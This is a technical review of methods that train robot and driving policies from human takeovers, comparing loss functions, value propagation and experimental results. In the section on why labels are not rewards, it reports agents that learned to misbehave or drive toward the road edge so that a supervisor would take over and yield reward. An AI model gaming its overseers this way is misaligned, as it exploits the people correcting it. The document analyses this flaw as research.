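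*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) also applies the forced label, to a humanoid robot that restocks supermarket shelves. It found that repeated rounds of training eventually made the robot worse, as the robot's own runs came to dominate the data. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead add a bonus reward to takeover steps in one of two value estimates, and also clone the corrections. The estimate with the bonus takes its next-state values from the other estimate, which keeps the bonus from raising the estimated value of states that lead up to a takeover. On a bag-assembly task, there were 17 takeovers during training with the bonus and 36 without it.

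All these positive marks depend on how well the person controls the robot. *ROVE* (2026), a study of a humanoid with dexterous hands, describes skilled operators who hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adjusted to its pose after taking over. HG-DAgger copied this behaviour, and the resulting robot often hesitated too. It scored below a policy trained on demonstrations alone on both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. *ROVE* places a penalty at the end of the adjustment phase when training the value estimate, so that fumbling is not counted as progress. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task.

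## Scoring both actions: proxy value propagation

Weighted copying leaves the displaced action out of training. Peng and colleagues include it in a method called proxy value propagation (PVP). They train a network Q(s, a) to give the human action a high score and the displaced action a low one, spread those scores to steps where the human didn't intervene, and have the agent choose the action with the highest score. The score is called a *proxy value* because it replaces the action value used in reinforcement learning, though it is learned without rewards.

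### The labels and the training loop

PVP keeps the agent's own steps in a novice buffer and the takeover steps, with both actions, in a human buffer. For each step drawn from the human buffer, the loss is

|Q(s, a_h) − 1|² + |Q(s, a_n) + 1|².

The loss is zero when the human's action scores +1 and the agent's action scores −1. In front of the obstacle, that means Q(s, −0.6) = 1 and Q(s, 0.1) = −1.

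Using these targets requires stronger assumptions than using the pair label, which only ranks the human's −0.6 above the agent's 0.1. PVP gives every human action in the log a target of +1, whether it prevented a crash or straightened a wobble. It gives every displaced agent action a target of −1, so −0.5 is scored the same as 0.1 even though it is much closer to the human's −0.6. If an action gets both labels in similar states, which can happen when several actions are acceptable, its score settles at the average of those labels.

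A second loss applies to every step in both buffers:

|Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′)|².

Here a is the action the machine carried out, the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′, and Q̂ is a copy of the network that lags behind the original. This is temporal-difference learning, the usual way to estimate an action value from the next state, but Peng and colleagues leave out the reward. The two losses hardly conflict in the middle of a takeover, because the next human action also scores about 1 and, with their γ of 0.99, the second target for the current human action is about 0.99.

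Training runs while the person supervises. After every step of driving, the software does the following:

1. It stores the step in the novice buffer or the human buffer.
2. It draws equal numbers of samples from the two buffers.
3. It adjusts Q once to reduce the sum of the two losses.
4. It adjusts the policy so that the policy's own action scores higher under Q.

The equal split in step 2 matters because takeovers become rare as the agent improves. In one case, a driving agent kept failing to accelerate at the start of an episode, although the person had shown it how several times. The acceleration lasted only a few steps, and the agent's own data far outnumbered those steps. Intervention-weighted regression uses the same equal split.

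The agent is deterministic, so it doesn't explore by adding random variation to its actions, as many reinforcement learning agents do. Peng and colleagues made it deterministic because the supervisors found a jittery car tiring to watch and hard to correct.

### Why the labels have a ceiling

HACO, the driving method that Li and colleagues published in 2022, already scored both actions. Its loss on a takeover step is the plain difference

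Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h),

which they adapted from conservative Q-learning, a technique for learning from fixed datasets that pushes down the values of actions the data does not support. HACO combines this difference with reward-free temporal-difference learning, a bonus for varied actions, and the angle-based takeover cost described earlier.

The difference has no minimum. If the two scores are 5 and −5, it equals −10, and moving them to 6 and −6 lowers it to −12. PVP's loss rises from 32 to 50 over the same move. Writing q_h and q_n for the two scores and multiplying out the squares shows how the losses are related:

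|q_h − 1|² + |q_n + 1|² = 2(q_n − q_h) + q_h² + q_n² + 2.

PVP's loss is therefore twice HACO's difference plus a penalty on large scores of either sign.

The penalty matters because the policy is trained to choose the highest-scoring action across the whole range, while a pair fixes the score at only two points. Suppose the network has learned a straight line from Q = −1 at steering 0.1 to Q = +1 at steering −0.6. The line continues to about 2.1 at full left, so the agent would steer off the road. PVP's labels don't rule this out, but they do stop the line from getting steeper, whereas HACO's difference keeps steepening it for as long as the pair stays in training. When the supervisor takes over from an agent that steers full left, PVP also labels that action −1, and the line has to bend.

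Peng and colleagues report a pattern that fits this account. People who drive with a gamepad tend to push the stick as far as it goes, which fills the log with extreme actions. In tests, agents trained with HACO on gamepad data never reached the destination, while those trained on keyboard and steering wheel data had success rates of 0.139 and 0.355. PVP's rates for the same three devices were 0.920, 0.857 and 0.808. A more direct test kept the rest of PVP and replaced only the bounded loss with the conservative one. In the driving simulator CARLA, this reduced the success rate from 0.73 to 0.266. The scores also grew much larger, and the scores of executed actions became hard to distinguish from those of proposed actions.

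### Why the labels are not rewards

The +1 and −1 cannot both serve as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, though that would seem simpler. The log has no next state for the displaced action, so only the +1 for the human action can be used as a reward.

Peng and colleagues tried that in a preliminary experiment, and the agent learned nothing useful however much the person intervened. Every human-controlled step gave a reward of +1, so the agent could collect the most reward by misbehaving until the person took over. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 for a takeover that never ends, and 0 for driving well without the person's help.

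A label sets an action's whole score, whereas a reward is only one term in the sum. Under PVP, the score cannot build up to 100 over a long takeover, because each human action has a target of 1 regardless of how many follow. The displaced action also gets its −1 directly, without needing a next state.

HACO had a similar loophole, even though it uses no rewards. When Li and colleagues removed its takeover cost, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road and failed every test. They explain that the proxy value describes the person and the agent driving together, so actions that provoke a rescue can have a high proxy value. PVP has no takeover cost, yet its agents did not learn this behaviour. Its lower ceiling on scores may be the reason, but PVP also differs from HACO in other ways, and no experiment isolates the cause.

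### How far blame travels back

The human usually takes over some steps after the action that prompted the takeover, so that earlier action's final score matters. The answer below is derived from the equations, not from experiments.

Suppose the agent steers 0.1 from step 0 to step 5. At step 6 the supervisor takes over and steers −0.6, while the agent still proposes 0.1. Once the network has fitted the labels, Q(s₆, −0.6) = 1 and Q(s₆, 0.1) = −1. Step 5 has no label, so its only target is γ times a score at s₆, and that target depends on which action at s₆ is scored.

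With the maximum, as in the published formula, it is the human's −0.6:

Q(s₅, 0.1) = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

The drift that nearly caused a crash scores almost as high as the rescue. Even the steering at step 0 inherits a value of at least 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94, and no negative value propagates back to earlier steps. A drive that reaches its destination without a takeover and without passing through any labelled state inherits nothing, because the value after the end of an episode is zero. The equations therefore assign higher values to heading for places where a person once took over, which is a smaller version of the earlier loophole.

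If the target uses the agent's current action at s₆ instead, the sign flips:

Q(s₅, 0.1) = 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99,

and the steering at step 0 inherits about −0.94. The drift now counts as a mistake.

PVP uses both kinds of target. For tasks with a short list of actions, Peng and colleagues built it on DQN, whose target takes the true maximum. For driving, they built it on TD3, whose target, as OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* explains, uses the policy's own next action and the lower of two separately trained scores. The blame in the driving tasks should therefore be temporary. The score passed back to the drift is negative while the policy still steers 0.1 at s₆, but becomes positive once the policy has learned to steer −0.6 there.

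This makes some sense, because a tight spot is less of a problem for an agent that knows the way out. But if the supervisor disliked the drift itself, and not just its last moment, this route leaves no lasting trace of that in the scores. Blame can also spread through generalization. If the network represents s₅ and s₆ similarly, the −1 on steering 0.1 at s₆ will lower the score of the same action at s₅, even though the temporal-difference target pushes the other way.

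Using the agent's own next action in the target also does not guarantee that the agent will avoid takeovers. HACO's target uses it too, and its agent still drove toward the edge of the road when the takeover cost was removed. With the cost included, HACO does penalize earlier actions that lead to takeovers, through a separate value function that adds up expected future takeover costs. However, this function is flawed because it pairs the cost of the agent's displaced action with the next state in the log, which the human's action produced.

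*RAPID* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, avoids the problem by moving the penalty to the last action the robot executed before each takeover, which receives a reward of −10. The log contains the state that followed this action, so ordinary value learning can pass the penalty on to earlier steps. If the supervisor reacts late, the penalty may still fall on an action that did not prompt the takeover.

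How much this matters depends on why people take over. In the kind of stall that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed, the fault lies in the steps before the takeover. A −1 on the action the human replaces captures little of that fault, and under the maximum the earlier steps inherit a positive score.

### The driving experiments of 2023

Peng and colleagues' main test used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. They trained on 50 scenes and tested on 50 others. A PVP run took 40,000 steps, or about an hour. The networks were small, with two layers of 256 units, and received distance readings and other numbers instead of images. In CARLA, the agents received an overhead image of the road and were trained and tested in the same town.

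| Method | Human-controlled steps, MetaDrive | Success, MetaDrive | Success, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 0.857 | 0.73 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 0.465 | 0.60 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 0.139 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 0.045 | 0.47 |

PVP came first in both simulators, though its lead over intervention-weighted regression was much smaller in CARLA. On MetaDrive it also scored slightly higher than the 0.82 of a standard reinforcement learning agent trained for a million steps with a hand-written reward. That agent had about 2,760 crashes during training, compared with about 77 for PVP. Intervention-weighted regression and HG-DAgger had fewer still, with 52 and 56.

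Switching off temporal-difference learning cut PVP's MetaDrive success rate from 0.857 to 0.220, less than half that of intervention-weighted regression, which doesn't use the displaced action. In this experiment, labelling both actions was better than copying only the human's only when the method also spread the labels to other steps. Adding the simulator's own reward also lowered PVP's success rate, from 0.857 to 0.755.

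In CARLA experiments that removed or changed other parts of PVP, success fell to 0.33 without balanced batches or without the novice buffer, to 0.467 with the simulator's reward added, and to 0.20 with an agent that acted partly at random. Each change lowered success by at least 0.25, so scoring both actions can't account for the whole gap between PVP and its rivals.

No run removed only the −1 label on the displaced action. Such a run would probably fail simply because PVP needs some action to score low. With only +1 labels, a network that scores every action in every state near 1 would satisfy both losses almost perfectly, and the agent would have no basis for choosing. A more informative test would give the −1 to a random action instead, which would show whether the agent's own proposal is a particularly useful negative example. Peng and colleagues report no such test.

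Besides their losses, the methods differed in how often they updated the agent and possibly in their starting data. PVP updates the agent after every step, so the supervisor always oversees the latest version, while intervention-weighted regression and HG-DAgger retrain in rounds. In HACO's original experiments, these two also started from 30,000 steps of ordinary human driving. Peng and colleagues reused the code from those experiments. If they kept the same set-up, only about 6,000 of the 35,800 human steps used for the 0.465 result came from takeovers, whereas all 14,600 of PVP's human steps did.

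The HACO figure deserves particular caution. Li and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.83 for HACO on MetaDrive with a steering wheel after 30,000 steps, averaged over three runs, and 0.64 for intervention-weighted regression. When Peng and colleagues ran HACO with a wheel, it reached 0.355. They used training batches of 128 instead of 1,024 and a learning rate three times as high. Either change, or the person at the wheel, could account for part of the drop. In the original HACO study, success fell from 0.83 to 0.397 when a supervisor intervened less often and kept control for longer each time.

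Five students took part in the PVP experiments, all in their twenties with a driving licence and some experience of video games. Each first completed at least ten successful practice episodes, and the order of methods and devices was random. Peng and colleagues report no spread for the rival human-supervised methods or the variants of PVP, which indicates a single run of each. They also tested every saved version of an agent and reported the best one. This raises every method's score and favours methods whose performance varies widely between versions.

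The participants also preferred PVP. They rated its performance 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for intervention-weighted regression and 3.3 for HACO. For freedom from stress, they gave PVP 4.7, intervention-weighted regression 4.5, and HACO 2.3. HACO's low score is consistent with the complaint about jittery agents.

The scores also reflect supervisors' habits. In one HACO scene with room to pass another vehicle on either side, the learned values were much higher on the right, the side people preferred. HACO's agents tended to drive slowly because supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing down. In MiniGrid, the grid world of rooms and doors, demonstrations had to be consistent. The agent sees only a small area and has no memory, so it cannot learn from a person who goes left on one visit and right on the next. If training fails, the code page for PVP, metadriverse's *pvp*, recommends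 demonstrating the same behaviour every time, such as always walking anticlockwise round the room until the door appears.

### What the safety bound covers

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how often undesired actions occur during training. Let κ be the probability that, on a given step, the agent does something undesired and the person fails to intervene. Let ε be the probability that a human action is itself undesired, and ψ the share of steps under human control. Then the expected number of undesired actions, with later ones discounted by γ, is at most

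(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ).

The bound holds because an undesired action comes either from the agent, with probability at most κ, or from the person, with probability at most εψ, and the discount factors over all steps sum to 1/(1 − γ). If κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.74, compared with 100 for an agent that takes an undesired action on every step.

Neither the labels nor the scores appear in the proof. It would hold even for an agent that never learned anything, because the safety comes from the supervisor. It therefore doesn't show how the agent will drive once the supervisor is gone, or whether the displaced actions were correctly scored −1. The bound accounts for missed takeovers through κ, but not for needless ones, which don't reduce safety during training but do put a false −1 into the human buffer.

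### Real robots and later uses

The original experiments all took place in simulators. Two years later, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, took the method to a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot under the name PVP4Real. They kept both labels and the reward-free temporal-difference loss, and added behaviour cloning to the policy's training. The policy now minimises

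−Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a_h|s),

with the second term on takeover steps only. They reasoned that the original method never explicitly held the policy close to what the person did. In the straight-line example above, the added term pulls the agent back from full left towards −0.6.

Training took 2,000 steps and at most 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision, with no pretraining. In one task, the delivery robot travelled along a corridor using raw colour and depth images. It passed static obstacles in 85 per cent of trials and moving people in 90 per cent, and made every emergency stop correctly. A policy cloned from a similar number of steps of ordinary human control succeeded in 50, 45 and 60 per cent of these tests respectively. In another task, the robots followed a walking person. The four-legged robot kept up with sharp turns in all 20 trials, although nobody had demonstrated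 a sharp turn in training. The cloned policy failed all 20.

These results show that a few minutes of takeovers can train a real robot from scratch. They don't show how much the displaced action contributed, because the only comparison on the real robots was cloning, which lacked takeovers, temporal-difference learning and the −1 labels. In a simulation with eight runs per method, PVP4Real needed less help from the expert than the original PVP. The expert was another trained network, which took over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the agent's proposed action. Unlike a human driver, it checked every proposal, so its labels were free of the timing and attention problems of human takeovers.

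A second group, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeated part of the MetaDrive comparison in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*. They obtained 0.81 for PVP, 0.70 for intervention-weighted regression and 0.30 for HG-DAgger. The order is the same as in 2023, but PVP's lead over intervention-weighted regression shrinks from 39 points to 11. PVP still used fewer than half as many human steps.

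Their own variant replaces the single score with a bell curve, centred on +1 for human actions and −1 for displaced ones, so that the network also estimates each score's uncertainty. Its temporal-difference target draws the next action from the agent's current policy, so by the derivation above, low scores can spread to earlier actions while the agent still acts badly. The variant reached a success rate of 0.83, too close to PVP's 0.81 to call an improvement. A further 950,000 steps of learning from a hand-written reward, with the human-guided policy as a fallback, raised success to 0.91. The group also trained a vehicle on campus roads over 100,000 steps. It completed its training route and handled a second, unfamiliar one, but they report no success rates or comparisons with other methods for the road test.

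Another method instead scores the need for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a proxy value that is high where a person would probably intervene, and the robot uses it to decide when to request a takeover. Temporal-difference learning again spreads the score to states where nobody has intervened. Here a high score at a takeover state should spread to the states before it, because a robot heading for trouble should ask for help before it gets there.

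## Training the policy directly on the pairs

Proxy value propagation first trains a score and then trains the policy to choose high-scoring actions. A policy that outputs probabilities does not need the score, because its probabilities already rank the actions at each state. Training only has to adjust the policy until it gives the human's action a higher probability than the agent's.

### The preference loss and direct preference optimization

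The usual loss for one pair is

−log sigmoid(β[log π(a_h|s) − log π(a_n|s)]).

This is the preference loss of the choice model, with log π(a|s) in place of the utility u(a). It equals log 2, about 0.69, when the policy gives both actions the same probability, and it approaches zero as the human's action becomes many times more probable than the agent's. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can fall even while both actions become less probable.

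The formula is a simplified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 for training language models on people's comparisons. DPO looks for a policy that chooses actions of high utility but stays close to a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, who learn from takeovers of a robot arm, write this trade-off as maximizing

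E[u(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The best policy is then π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) e^(u(a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the utility gives

u(a) = β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z(s).

The choice model depends only on differences between utilities, so the Z(s) term cancels and the loss becomes

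−log sigmoid(β[log(π(a_h|s)/π_ref(a_h|s)) − log(π(a_n|s)/π_ref(a_n|s))]).

If the reference policy gives both actions the same probability, its terms cancel and the first formula remains. Cai and colleagues use that simpler version, known as contrastive preference optimization, because it needs no pretrained reference policy.

### Why a pair alone steers the car off the road

Suppose the policy in front of the obstacle draws its steering value from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and a fixed standard deviation of 0.3. The log-probability of steering a is then −(a − m)²/0.18 plus a constant. For the pair of −0.6 and 0.1, the gap inside the loss is

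[(0.1 − m)² − (−0.6 − m)²]/0.18 = (−1.4m − 0.35)/0.18.

The m² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line in m. The gap keeps growing as m falls, and the loss keeps shrinking.

| Mean steering m | Gap | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 0.1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.7 | 2.79 | 0.84 | crash |
| −0.6 | 2.7 | 0.06 | 0.57 | passes safely |
| −1 | 5.8 | 0.003 | 0.44 | leaves the road |

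With β = 1, little loss remains once the mean reaches −0.6, so training may stop before it does harm. With β = 0.1, the value Cai and colleagues use, the slope of the loss at −0.6 is still about three quarters of its value at 0.1. The pair ranks −0.6 above 0.1 and contains no information about −1, but because the policy is Gaussian, the loss keeps falling as the mean moves left, even past −0.6.

*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026), a paper on training with negative examples, gives the general form of this push. If good actions have total weight p and average μ₊, and bad actions have total weight q and average μ₋, the push on the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is

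[pμ₊ − qμ₋ − (p − q)m]/σ².

A pair gives both actions the same weight, so the mean m drops out of the formula, and the push on the mean always points from the displaced action towards the human one, even after the mean has passed it. If the displaced actions weigh more, the push grows stronger the further the mean has moved. If the human actions weigh more, the push is zero at some point, and the mean can settle there.

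An imitation term creates such a resting point because it adds weight only to the human's action. If training minimises the preference loss plus −log π(a_h|s), with β = 0.1, the mean settles at about −0.63, slightly past the human's action but well inside the safe range.

A reference policy doesn't have this effect. If π_ref is the original policy with mean 0.1, its gap is the constant −2.7. DPO subtracts that constant from the trained policy's gap, which still grows without limit. The subtraction changes the strength of the push but not its direction.

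A policy that also learns its standard deviation can widen the gap in another way. At a mean of −0.6, halving the standard deviation to 0.15 raises the gap from 2.7 to 10.9 without any change in the average steering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, warn that this makes gradients unstable as a policy becomes more certain. Their method, PACT, compares the mean action with each side of the pair instead:

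‖m − a_h‖² + 1/(‖m − a_n‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first term pulls the mean towards the human action and the second repels it from the displaced one, with a force that fades with distance.

Minimising this loss alone would also move the policy to full left in the steering example, where the loss is about 2.04 at −0.6 and 0.99 at −1. PACT adds it to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task, which can keep the policy from going to such extremes. On a block-insertion task, removing this loss lowered success after 30 minutes of training from 90 to 80 per cent and raised the share of human-controlled steps from 32.5 to 45 per cent.

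The overshoot also depends on how the policy represents actions. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car whose network scores 4,096 fixed trajectories and a short list of throttle, brake and steering settings. Raising one entry's score does not automatically raise the score of a more extreme entry. Their version of the loss also drops to zero once the expert's action is the policy's most probable one. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state supplied the takeovers.

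The pretrained car completed 25.4 per cent of 220 test routes. The rate rose to 29.8 per cent with imitation of the takeovers, 33.2 per cent with the preference loss alone and 34.9 per cent with imitation followed by the preference loss. The standard error of a difference between two of these rates is about four percentage points, so the results don't establish a ranking of the three training methods. They do show that preference training without imitation doesn't always fail when the policy starts out competent and chooses from a list.

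### Predictive preference learning

Cai and colleagues' predictive preference learning (PPL) combines the preference loss with an imitation term. It addresses a side effect of previews, which is that people take over early. The log therefore contains examples of steering from safe positions but none from positions close to the obstacle, where the agent may still end up once it drives alone.

PPL fills this hole with predicted states. At each step of a takeover, the software does the following:

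1. It records the person's action a_h and draws an action a_n from the agent's current policy.
2. It predicts the next L states that would follow if the agent repeated a_n.
3. It stores the label "a_h is better than a_n" for the current state and for each of the L predicted states.

With L = 4, every takeover step yields five pairs, although the person acted in only one of the five states. The imitation term uses only the states where the person acted.

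In the steering example, the fourth predicted state is 0.4 seconds ahead, with the car closer to the obstacle and slightly further right. The copied pair still ranks −0.6 above 0.1. This is probably correct, although a car that close might need −0.8. If it does, copying −0.6 as an exact target would teach too gentle a swerve, whereas the comparison only requires −0.6 to be better than 0.1. In states further ahead, even the comparison becomes doubtful, because nobody knows what the person would have done there.

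Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on how much worse the agent performs than the person. Let J be the expected total reward of a policy, π_h the person's policy and π the agent's. Then

J(π_h) − J(π) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · (√[(ε + 4(βM + log 2)δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8] + 2δ_dist).

Three of these quantities describe the training:

- δ_dist is the distance between the states the agent visits and the states in the preference data.
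- δ_pref is the average distance between the stored pairs and the pairs that the person and the agent would have produced if each had acted in that state.
- ε is the amount by which the agent's preference loss exceeds the loss of the person's own policy.

Both distances run from 0 to 1. U bounds the difference in value between two actions in the same state, and M bounds the difference in their log-probabilities. A longer horizon L covers more of the states the agent will visit, which lowers δ_dist, but it also copies actions into states where they fit less well, which raises δ_pref.

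The bound explains why an intermediate L should work best, but it is too loose to predict performance. For the Gaussian policy above with a mean of −0.6, log-probabilities differ by up to 14.2 across the steering range. With M = 14.2 and β = 0.1, the term βM²/8 alone makes the square root about 1.6. Even an untrained agent satisfies the inequality with the square root replaced by 1, so the bound is uninformative at these values. A smaller β shrinks that term but magnifies the effect of wrong pairs. At β = 0.005, δ_pref would have to stay below about 0.3 per cent for the bound to be informative.

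In the driving experiments, success peaked at L = 4 and declined for longer horizons. With L between 3 and 5, agents trained for 10,000 steps did better than agents trained with proxy value propagation for 15,000. Cai and colleagues used L = 6 for a simulated arm that places a ring over a peg.

### The driving results and what produced them

Five students supervised the main MetaDrive experiment. After 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, PPL reached a test success rate of 0.76, compared with 0.46 for proxy value propagation and 0.23 for intervention-weighted regression. The standard deviations over five training runs were between 0.07 and 0.10. The students also controlled the car for fewer steps with PPL, about 2,900 compared with 4,900 and 5,200 for the other two methods.

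These figures measure how fast the methods learn more than how well they can eventually perform. Peng and colleagues had reported 0.857 for proxy value propagation after 40,000 steps, and Cai and colleagues ran their human-supervised comparison for fewer steps.

The preview alone can't explain PPL's lead. In a second set of experiments, a trained network replaced the person and followed the same takeover rule with every method. It took over for ten steps whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. Proxy value propagation reached 0.56 and intervention-weighted regression 0.33 after 10,000 steps, while PPL reached 0.80 after 6,000.

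With the same artificial supervisor, Cai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of PPL and measured success after 10,000 steps.

| Training signal | Success |
|---|---|
| Preference loss and imitation | 0.81 |
| Imitation only | 0.42 |
| Preference loss only | 0.04 |
| Both losses, random action in place of the displaced one | 0.38 |
| Both losses, random action in place of the human one in the pairs | 0.45 |
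| Copying the human action in the states of the preference data, no displaced action | 0.36 |

The collapse to 0.04 fits the overshoot calculation. The supervisor had to control 5,800 of the 10,000 steps in that run, compared with 1,800 when training used both losses. Cai and colleagues likewise say imitation helps by keeping the policy near the demonstrations.

The random-action test provides the control that was missing for proxy value propagation. Success fell from 0.81 to 0.38, no better than imitation alone, when a random action replaced the agent's displaced action as the negative example. The agent's own proposal is thus a much more useful negative example than an arbitrary action, at least when a supervisor regularly checks where the proposals lead. Human supervisors are less systematic, and no run repeated the test with them.

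Copying the human action into the predicted states did not help either, giving 0.36 compared with 0.42 for imitation in the real takeover states only. The predicted states helped only when training treated the human action there as better than the agent's, rather than as a target to copy. One would expect this benefit, because a comparison requires a weaker assumption than imitation does.

Replacing the loss with DPO gave almost the same result, 0.80, but required a reference policy trained on 10,000 steps of expert driving. Two other preference losses did much worse. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the actions, reached 0.35, and SLiC-HF, which stops widening the gap once it exceeds a margin, reached 0.32. Limiting the gap therefore did not ensure good results, even with the imitation term, though such losses are sensitive to the size of the target or margin.

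### PHIL's test with the same corrections

PPL's experiments compared learning methods using agents that each collected their own data. PHIL, the headset-based method from Jiang and colleagues, allows a more controlled comparison because its policy stays fixed during data collection and different training methods can use the same recordings.

PHIL's main policy is a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and turns it into an action chunk in several steps. The probability of a given chunk is hard to compute for such a policy. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the policy's ordinary imitation loss ℓ, which is low for chunks that the policy reproduces well. With A_h for the executed chunk and A_n for the displaced one, the loss for a pair is

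−log sigmoid(β[ℓ(A_n) − ℓ(A_h)]).

For a Gaussian policy with ℓ = −log π, this is the preference loss from before. PHIL adds an imitation term only for the original demonstrations, so the corrections affect training only through the pairs. PPL also clones the person's actions during takeovers, in addition to comparing them with the agent's.

The test covered four tasks on a real arm: picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot (moving a pot to a stove, adding the carrot and closing the lid) and putting a lemon in a drawer. The starting policies had learned from three demonstrations for the banana and ten for each of the other tasks. Jiang and colleagues then trained them on five episodes with corrections, either by cloning the corrected chunks, as in HG-DAgger, or by using the pairs. In the proactive condition, both methods received the same corrected chunks. The mixed condition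 combined two proactive episodes with three reactive ones.

| Corrections | Training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting policy | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Proactive | Cloning | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Proactive | Pairs | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Reactive | Cloning | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Reactive | Pairs | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Mixed | Cloning | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
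| Mixed | Pairs | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Each success rate in the table is the percentage of 25 rollouts that succeeded. A rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 14. A difference on a single task must therefore reach about 28 points, or two standard errors, before chance in the rollouts becomes an unlikely explanation.

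On proactive data, only the towel task's gain, from 40 to 68 per cent, reaches that level, and it barely does. The carrot task's gain of 24 points falls short, and the other two tasks show little or no difference. Training on the pairs raises the average across tasks by 14 points, with a standard error of about 7, which is moderate evidence that the displaced action helps. On reactive data, it lowers the average by six points, which is within the sampling error.

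The difference is much larger on mixed data, where cloning beats training on the pairs by 32 to 48 points on every task, and by 40 points on average with a standard error of about 6. Training on the pairs leaves the policy no better than it was before any correction. The experiment's clearest result is therefore one where training on pairs did harm.

Proactive corrections also keep their advantage over reactive ones under pair training, averaging 54 per cent against 31, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. Under cloning, the averages are 40 and 37 per cent. The standard errors cover only chance in the test rollouts, so another operator, another five episodes or another training run could shift a whole row of results.

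Jiang and colleagues' main comparison changed both the data and the loss, so it can't separate their effects. HG-DAgger used reactive corrections, while PHIL used proactive ones. Across all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, success rose from 44.0 per cent with HG-DAgger to 70.3 per cent with PHIL for the diffusion policy, and from 57.8 to 76.9 per cent for a pretrained vision-language-action model.

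The same study also used the displaced chunk to train a *residual policy*, which learned the difference between the displaced and corrected motions and added it to the original policy's output. On reactive corrections, it averaged 51 per cent over all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, compared with 44 per cent for cloning.

### Possible reasons for the failures

The experiment doesn't show why training on pairs depends so strongly on the kind of correction. One possible reason is that some labels are wrong. During reactive collection, the operator wears no headset and never sees the plans labeled as worse, so some of those plans may have been sound.

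Reactive corrections also contain retreats from mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared cloned policies trained with reactive and proactive corrections, counting unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, in 120 successful runs for each type. Policies trained with reactive corrections made 214 of these movements, compared with 21 for those trained with proactive corrections. A pair from a reactive takeover can rank a retreat above the policy's planned forward movement. A policy that generalizes from this pair may avoid moving forward in states where it should.

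This could make pairs in the mixed data conflict. Suppose the person reaches smoothly for the carrot in a proactive episode, and in a reactive one pulls back after a missed grasp while the policy proposes to reach. Reaching is the preferred action in the first pair and the rejected action in the second, so the pairs conflict if the two states look alike to the policy. Cloning can keep both movements as alternatives, whereas the preference loss makes each movement less likely wherever it is the rejected action.

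The conflict could be worse because PHIL has no term that trains the policy to imitate the corrections. Its loss falls when the policy gets worse at reproducing the displaced chunk, even if it gets no better at reproducing the corrected one, and a flexible policy can do that in many ways. PPL's collapse without imitation fits this explanation. But PHIL also omits the imitation term on unmixed data, where the pairs did not ruin the policy, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the mixed condition with a cloning term for the corrections would test the idea.

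The settings may also be unsuitable. The weight of the preference loss and the value of β determine how strongly each pair changes the policy, and values that suit one dataset may destabilise training on another.

### Keeping the policy fixed and learning a separate score

Tang and colleagues freeze the policy and use the same sigmoid loss to train a separate network, F(s, a), to score the human's chunk above one that the policy generates from the same state. The policy builds each chunk from noise in several steps, and at each step the software nudges the chunk in the direction that increases F fastest.

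Overshoot is a problem here too, because a pair determines which of two chunks should score higher but not how steeply the score should rise between or beyond them. Tang and colleagues add two penalties. One limits the slope of F at the actions in the pairs. The other flattens F near actions from 50 complete demonstrations, so that the score doesn't change the policy where it already behaves like an expert.

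They tested the method on a real robot arm that inserted four kinds of plug, with 50 trials per task. Each task had 50 episodes with takeovers, and each episode contained two to five seconds of human control.

| Variant | Mean success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 69.0 |
| Cloning of the takeovers | 84.5 |
| Score with both penalties | 90.5 |
| Score without the slope limit, weaker nudges | 81.0 |
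| Score without the demonstrations, weaker nudges | 74.5 |
| Score from the pairs alone, weaker nudges | 69.0 |
| Score from randomly reversed pairs | 63.5 |

The version trained on the pairs alone moved too erratically to test when the nudges were at full strength. After Tang and colleagues weakened the nudges enough for stable motion, it did no better than the frozen policy. The pairs helped only when something limited how far the score could push, and in this case the demonstrations provided much of that limit.

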